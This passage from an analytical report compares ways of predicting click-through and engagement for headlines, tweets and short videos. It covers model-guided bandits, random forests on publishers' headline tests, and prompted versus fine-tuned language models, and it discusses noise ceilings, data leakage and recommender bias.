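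|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 8.7% | 7.0% | 0.1% (not significant) |
| 200 | 40 | 8.2% | 5.0% | 1.8% |
| 400 | 80 | 5.8% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| 600 | 120 | 4.8% | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 5.1% | 2.2% | 5.0% |

The largest gains are less impressive in light of the second column. With ten impressions per headline and a click rate of 1.35%, most headlines in the A/B test got no clicks, so the "leader" was close to a random choice. The 8.7% gain at that traffic level mainly shows that the model beats guessing. The A/B test's near-random choice partly explains why LOLA's advantage is greatest when traffic is limited, a point Ye and colleagues stress in their journal abstract.

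The model alone and the bandit drew about the same number of clicks when each headline had between 400 and 600 impressions. The model did better with less traffic and the bandit did better with more. That range is a little below the rough estimate of 600 from the hit rates. The A/B test suggests an even lower value, because it matched the model alone at the longest horizon after testing each headline on only 200 impressions. Popular stories may explain this, because they supply a large share of the clicks and a short test is more informative when many readers click.

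The simulation also tends to favor live testing, because it treats the measured click rates as the true rates, and luck has spread the measured rates further apart. With r² = 0.69, the differences between headlines in the simulation are about 20% too large. This inflates the gain from finding the best headline for methods that learn from clicks, but not for the model, whose choice is fixed before the test and can't adapt to chance differences in the measured rates. LOLA's 5.0% lead over the model alone is therefore probably too high.

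The gains for a single story are small. At the average click rate, four headlines with 1,000 impressions each would bring in about 54 clicks, and a 5% increase would add fewer than three. A publisher has to run many tests, as Upworthy did, for gains this small to matter.

Predictions help much less when the aim is to find the best headline reliably than when it is to collect clicks during the test. Ye and colleagues built a version of LOLA for the first aim, counting a choice as a success if every headline selected was within half a percentage point of the best. It succeeded 2.4 percentage points more often than an A/B test with similar traffic and needed 1.5% fewer impressions. The predictions also worked best at a lower weight, equal to 300 imaginary impressions instead of 1,000.

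## Evidence from other audiences and platforms

LOLA's simulated gains, like nearly all the accuracy figures so far, come from data on one English-language site, whose readers arrived mostly through social feeds between 2013 and 2015. A newspaper's readers may go straight to its home page and see each headline among twenty others. Different wording may attract them, and their clicks may be harder to predict.

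A limited search found no study that scored a current language model on another publisher's headline tests. The available evidence comes from a conventional predictor on other publishers' tests, and from language models on tweets, news feeds and short videos.

### Headline tests at 293 news sites

Hagar and colleagues started with just over a million tests that publishers ran with Chartbeat's software between April 2015 and April 2020. They dropped non-English tests and tests in which the software never identified a winner with confidence, which left 140,918 tests from 293 sites. The remaining tests ran on home pages and section pages, and nearly three quarters compared only two headlines.

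The researchers used a random forest to predict each headline's CTR relative to the average for its test. Its inputs included averaged word vectors, visible features such as length, and the site where the test ran. The researchers then counted how often the headline with the highest prediction won.

| Headlines in the test | Chance | Random forest picks the winner | Repeated tests with the same winner |
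|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 61% | 74.0% |
| 3 | 33% | 47% | 59.0% |
| 4 | 25% | 40% | 56.4% |

The 61% accuracy on two-headline tests is well below the 69.4% that word counts alone achieved on Upworthy's significant pairs. Narrow gaps in CTR probably don't explain the lower accuracy. The median winner had a CTR 23% above its test's average, which in a two-headline test would put it 60% above the loser. Stopping a test once one headline is clearly ahead exaggerates such gaps, but luck probably doesn't explain all of a gap that wide.

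The method is probably part of the explanation. A single model covered all 293 sites, its averaged word vectors ignored word order, and it predicted each headline's advantage without the competing headlines as input. Home-page readers may also be less predictable than Upworthy's, but nobody has tried the same method on both sets of tests.

Hagar and colleagues treat the share of repeated tests with the same winner as a rough upper limit on accuracy. That limit is too low, because a repeat compares two noisy results, while a prediction is scored against only one. Under the bell-curve model, 74% agreement implies an r² of about 0.68 and a noise ceiling of about 81%. Both nearly match the Upworthy estimates, though partly by luck, since publishers chose which tests to repeat and some repeats ran on different sites. The ceiling for the main set should be higher than 81%, because every test in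 it had a clear winner. At least 20 percentage points of the random forest's error on two-headline tests therefore can't be explained by noise.

On repeated tests alone, the random forest matched or slightly exceeded the repeat rates. Hagar and colleagues attribute this to the site's identity, but that was one of the least important inputs they kept. Leakage could also explain the result, because the random split they describe could put one run of a test in the training data and another in the test data. There were only 4,698 repeated tests, so any leakage should have little effect on the overall scores.

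Some of the cues that predict clicks also seem to differ between publishers. Longer headlines tended to win at Upworthy, while shorter ones did very slightly better at Chartbeat's clients (a correlation of −0.020 between character count and relative CTR). A model trained on Upworthy's tests could rank longer headlines higher on a site where length doesn't help. Headlines with question marks may do worse more generally. Hagar and colleagues cite a 2017 study of email newsletters by Kuiken and colleagues, in which headlines that weren't questions also drew more clicks.

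The obvious next step is to check whether a model trained on Upworthy's tests can predict the results of another publisher's tests. Jung and An plan to release two of their models, so a publisher with an archive of tests could do this without training its own.

Tests of whole web pages give little reason to expect prompted models to pick winners well outside headlines. Dooskin found that Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the recorded winners of 330 tests only slightly more than chance would predict (kappa 0.14). The more expensive Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better on 159 of those tests. About 44% of the recorded winners came from tests without a significant result, and Flash agreed with those winners more than with the reliable ones. Dooskin suspects that the model and the people who compiled the catalogue of tests share the same beliefs about good design.

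### Why a recommender's logs are weaker evidence

Most of the other comparisons use logs from platforms that personalize what each person sees. Headline tests assign headlines to readers at random. These platforms instead show each item mostly to people likely to respond to it, so its click rate depends on its audience as well as its wording.

Take an invented log in which each headline received 1,000 impressions:

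| | Fans of the topic | Other readers | CTR in the log | CTR with half of each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline A | 900 impressions, 4% click | 100 impressions, 1% click | 3.7% | 2.5% |
| Headline B | 100 impressions, 5% click | 900 impressions, 2% click | 2.3% | 3.5% |

Headline B does better with both groups, but headline A has the higher click-through rate in the log because the recommender showed A mostly to fans. B would win a randomized test, which would show both headlines to the same mix of readers.

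A model trained on this log would learn to pick A. Testing it on a held-out part of the log wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the same recommender produced both parts. This also gives fine-tuned models an advantage over prompted ones, since only they could have learned the recommender's biases.

Maiorano compared Reddit titles and ranked different articles in a news dataset by clicks per appearance in recommended lists. He similarly warns that neither comparison controls for who saw each item.

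### Two tweets from the same brand

Log data can come closer to an experiment if researchers compare similar items from the same source. In *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Singh, Singla and colleagues at Adobe (2024) paired tweets that the same company had posted within 45 days of each other. The tweets in each pair had similar meanings but different wording and clearly different numbers of likes. The researchers collected about 1.6 million pairs for their benchmark, PersuasionBench.

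In one task, Singh and colleagues asked a model to pick which of two tweets got more likes. They showed each pair in both orders and used three test sets: a random sample, tweets from companies absent from the training data, and tweets posted after the training period.

| Model | Random sample | Unseen companies | Later tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 57.1% | 57.9% | 56.8% |
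| GPT-4o, ten examples | 62.1% | 61.9% | 59.7% |
| Vicuna 13B, five examples | 50.1% | 50.9% | 50.7% |
| Vicuna 13B, trained on single tweets | 77.9% | 76.1% | 77.5% |
| Vicuna 13B, trained on single tweets and pairs | 80.9% | 77.3% | 78.2% |

Vicuna, an open model, did no better than chance when prompted with five examples, but training raised its accuracy to between 76% and 81%. Most of the gain came from training it on single tweets, both to predict a tweet's likes and to write a tweet for a given number of likes. This fits the result at Upworthy, where a fine-tuned model that scored one headline at a time did as well as one that was given all the competing headlines.

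The score on unseen companies matters most to a publisher with no past tests, because it suggests that training on other publishers' results could help, though this may take a lot of data. After half as much training, the model that also learned from pairs scored 73.3% on the random sample but only 64.5% on unseen companies.

These numbers don't isolate the effect of wording. The two tweets went out at different times, many had images, and the benchmark doesn't adjust likes for how many people saw each tweet. A tweet could have more likes because Twitter showed it more widely or because it coincided with a product launch. Singh and colleagues found no significant correlation between the time separating two tweets and their difference in likes, which makes steady growth in a company's following a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out one-off events.

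The gap between prompting and training also reflects a difference in data. GPT-4o had at most ten examples in its prompt, while the trained models learned from three million tweets. GPT-4o is now an old model, so a current one might score higher.

### News clicks, likes and watch time

Jung and An repeated their comparison of prompting and fine-tuning on three other datasets, using Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the 8B Qwen model.

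The **news clicks** come from MSN, Microsoft's news site, in late 2019. Each list contains one article that a reader clicked and up to four that the same reader didn't. The articles cover different stories, so the task is mainly to predict what interests the reader, not how wording affects clicks.

The **watch-time** data come from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app that inserted some videos into people's feeds at random. Each pair is two videos of similar length that one viewer saw on the same day. The viewer watched only one of them to the end or for more than about 18 seconds, and the models had to use the captions to pick which one.

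The models judged from a short video's title and category whether its likes per view were in the top or bottom quarter for its platform. The data come from MicroLens, which records total likes and views from a Chinese platform with a recommender.

| Task | Chance | Sonnet, prompted | 8B, fine-tuned | Sonnet with history | 8B with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News clicks, 1,000 lists | 22.1% | 28.7% | 31.0% | 38.1% | 40.2% |
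| Watch time, 1,000 pairs | 50% | 53.5% | 55.9% | 59.4% | 56.1% |
| Likes per view, title and category, 942 videos | 50% | 60.6% | 71.8% | – | – |
| Likes per view, with frame descriptions | 50% | 61.7% | 79.1% | – | – |

Including up to ten headlines that the reader had clicked before raised accuracy at predicting news clicks by 9.35 points for Sonnet (interval 6.0 to 12.6) and 9.20 points for the fine-tuned model (5.5 to 12.9). The fine-tuned model's small lead disappeared on 3,000 new lists, where it scored 38.1% and Sonnet scored 38.6%. The interval for the difference rules out a lead of more than 1.2 points for the fine-tuned model. A publisher that knows what a reader has clicked could therefore do about as well by prompting Sonnet as by fine-tuning a model.

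The history helped Sonnet only when the question was about that reader. When Jung and An asked which article had the highest click rate among all users, Sonnet scored 30.7% without the history and 30.4% with it.

No method that ignored the viewer predicted watch time much better than chance. The fine-tuned model scored 56.2% on the full set of 3,000 pairs, and the embedding classifier scored 55.2%. Even choosing the video that a larger share of earlier viewers had watched for long was right only 53.6% of the time, which suggests that a video's general appeal matters little here. Adding the viewer's history raised Sonnet's accuracy by 5.9 points but the fine-tuned model's by only 0.2, so the training probably failed to teach the smaller model to use that history.

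Fine-tuning had its clearest advantage on likes per view. Jung and An had Claude Haiku describe four still frames from each video and gave the descriptions to every method. The descriptions raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy by 7.3 points (4.7 to 10.1) but Sonnet's by 1.1, with an interval that includes zero. On 200 new videos with frame descriptions, the fine-tuned model led by 20 points (11.5 to 28.5). With titles and categories alone, it led by 9 points, with an interval that just reaches zero.

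A simple model that used only length scored 68.6%, close to the fine-tuned model's 71.8% without frames. Jung and An's tables call this the video's length, but an appendix heading refers to title length. Because length alone predicted so well, Jung and An trained and tested the 8B model again on videos matched for length. The fine-tuned model scored 15.3 points higher than the length model's 49.3%, so it had learned something besides length. It could still have learned which kinds of videos the recommender shows to people who readily press "like".

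### Averages and individual readers

These results suggest that training on outcomes helps when the text contains a lot of information about the outcome, and that knowing about the reader matters more when readers want different things. The best support comes from comparisons within one dataset, where little else changes. Adding frame descriptions widened the fine-tuned model's lead over Sonnet from 11 points to 17, and adding a reader's history made both models more accurate at predicting news clicks.

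Comparisons between the datasets are weaker because the datasets differ in several ways at once. Most importantly, headline CTR and likes per view are averages over many people, which cancel out much of the variation in individual taste, while the news and watch-time tasks concern one person's choice. The contrast may therefore come more from whether the task is to predict an average or one person's choice than from the platform or the behavior.

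Jung and An had planned a comparison that would have helped to separate these explanations. The task would have been to pick which of two MSN articles had the higher click rate among all readers. They didn't run it because only 821 usable pairs remained after they removed articles that appeared in the training data, and they had set a minimum of 1,000 in advance.

It is also hard to show independently that a text contains little information about an outcome. The main evidence that captions contain little information about watch time is that the models predicted it poorly, and a better model might predict it better from the same captions. Each fine-tuned result on these datasets comes from a single training run, with settings that Jung and An had chosen for Upworthy. Three datasets make the pattern a plausible hypothesis, but they are too few to predict how much training would help on a new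 platform.

Upworthy's tests, despite their age, are the closest match for a publisher that shows everyone the same headline, because such a publisher cares about the average response. Choosing a different headline for each reader is more like the task on MSN, where ten of a reader's past clicks helped more than fine-tuning did.
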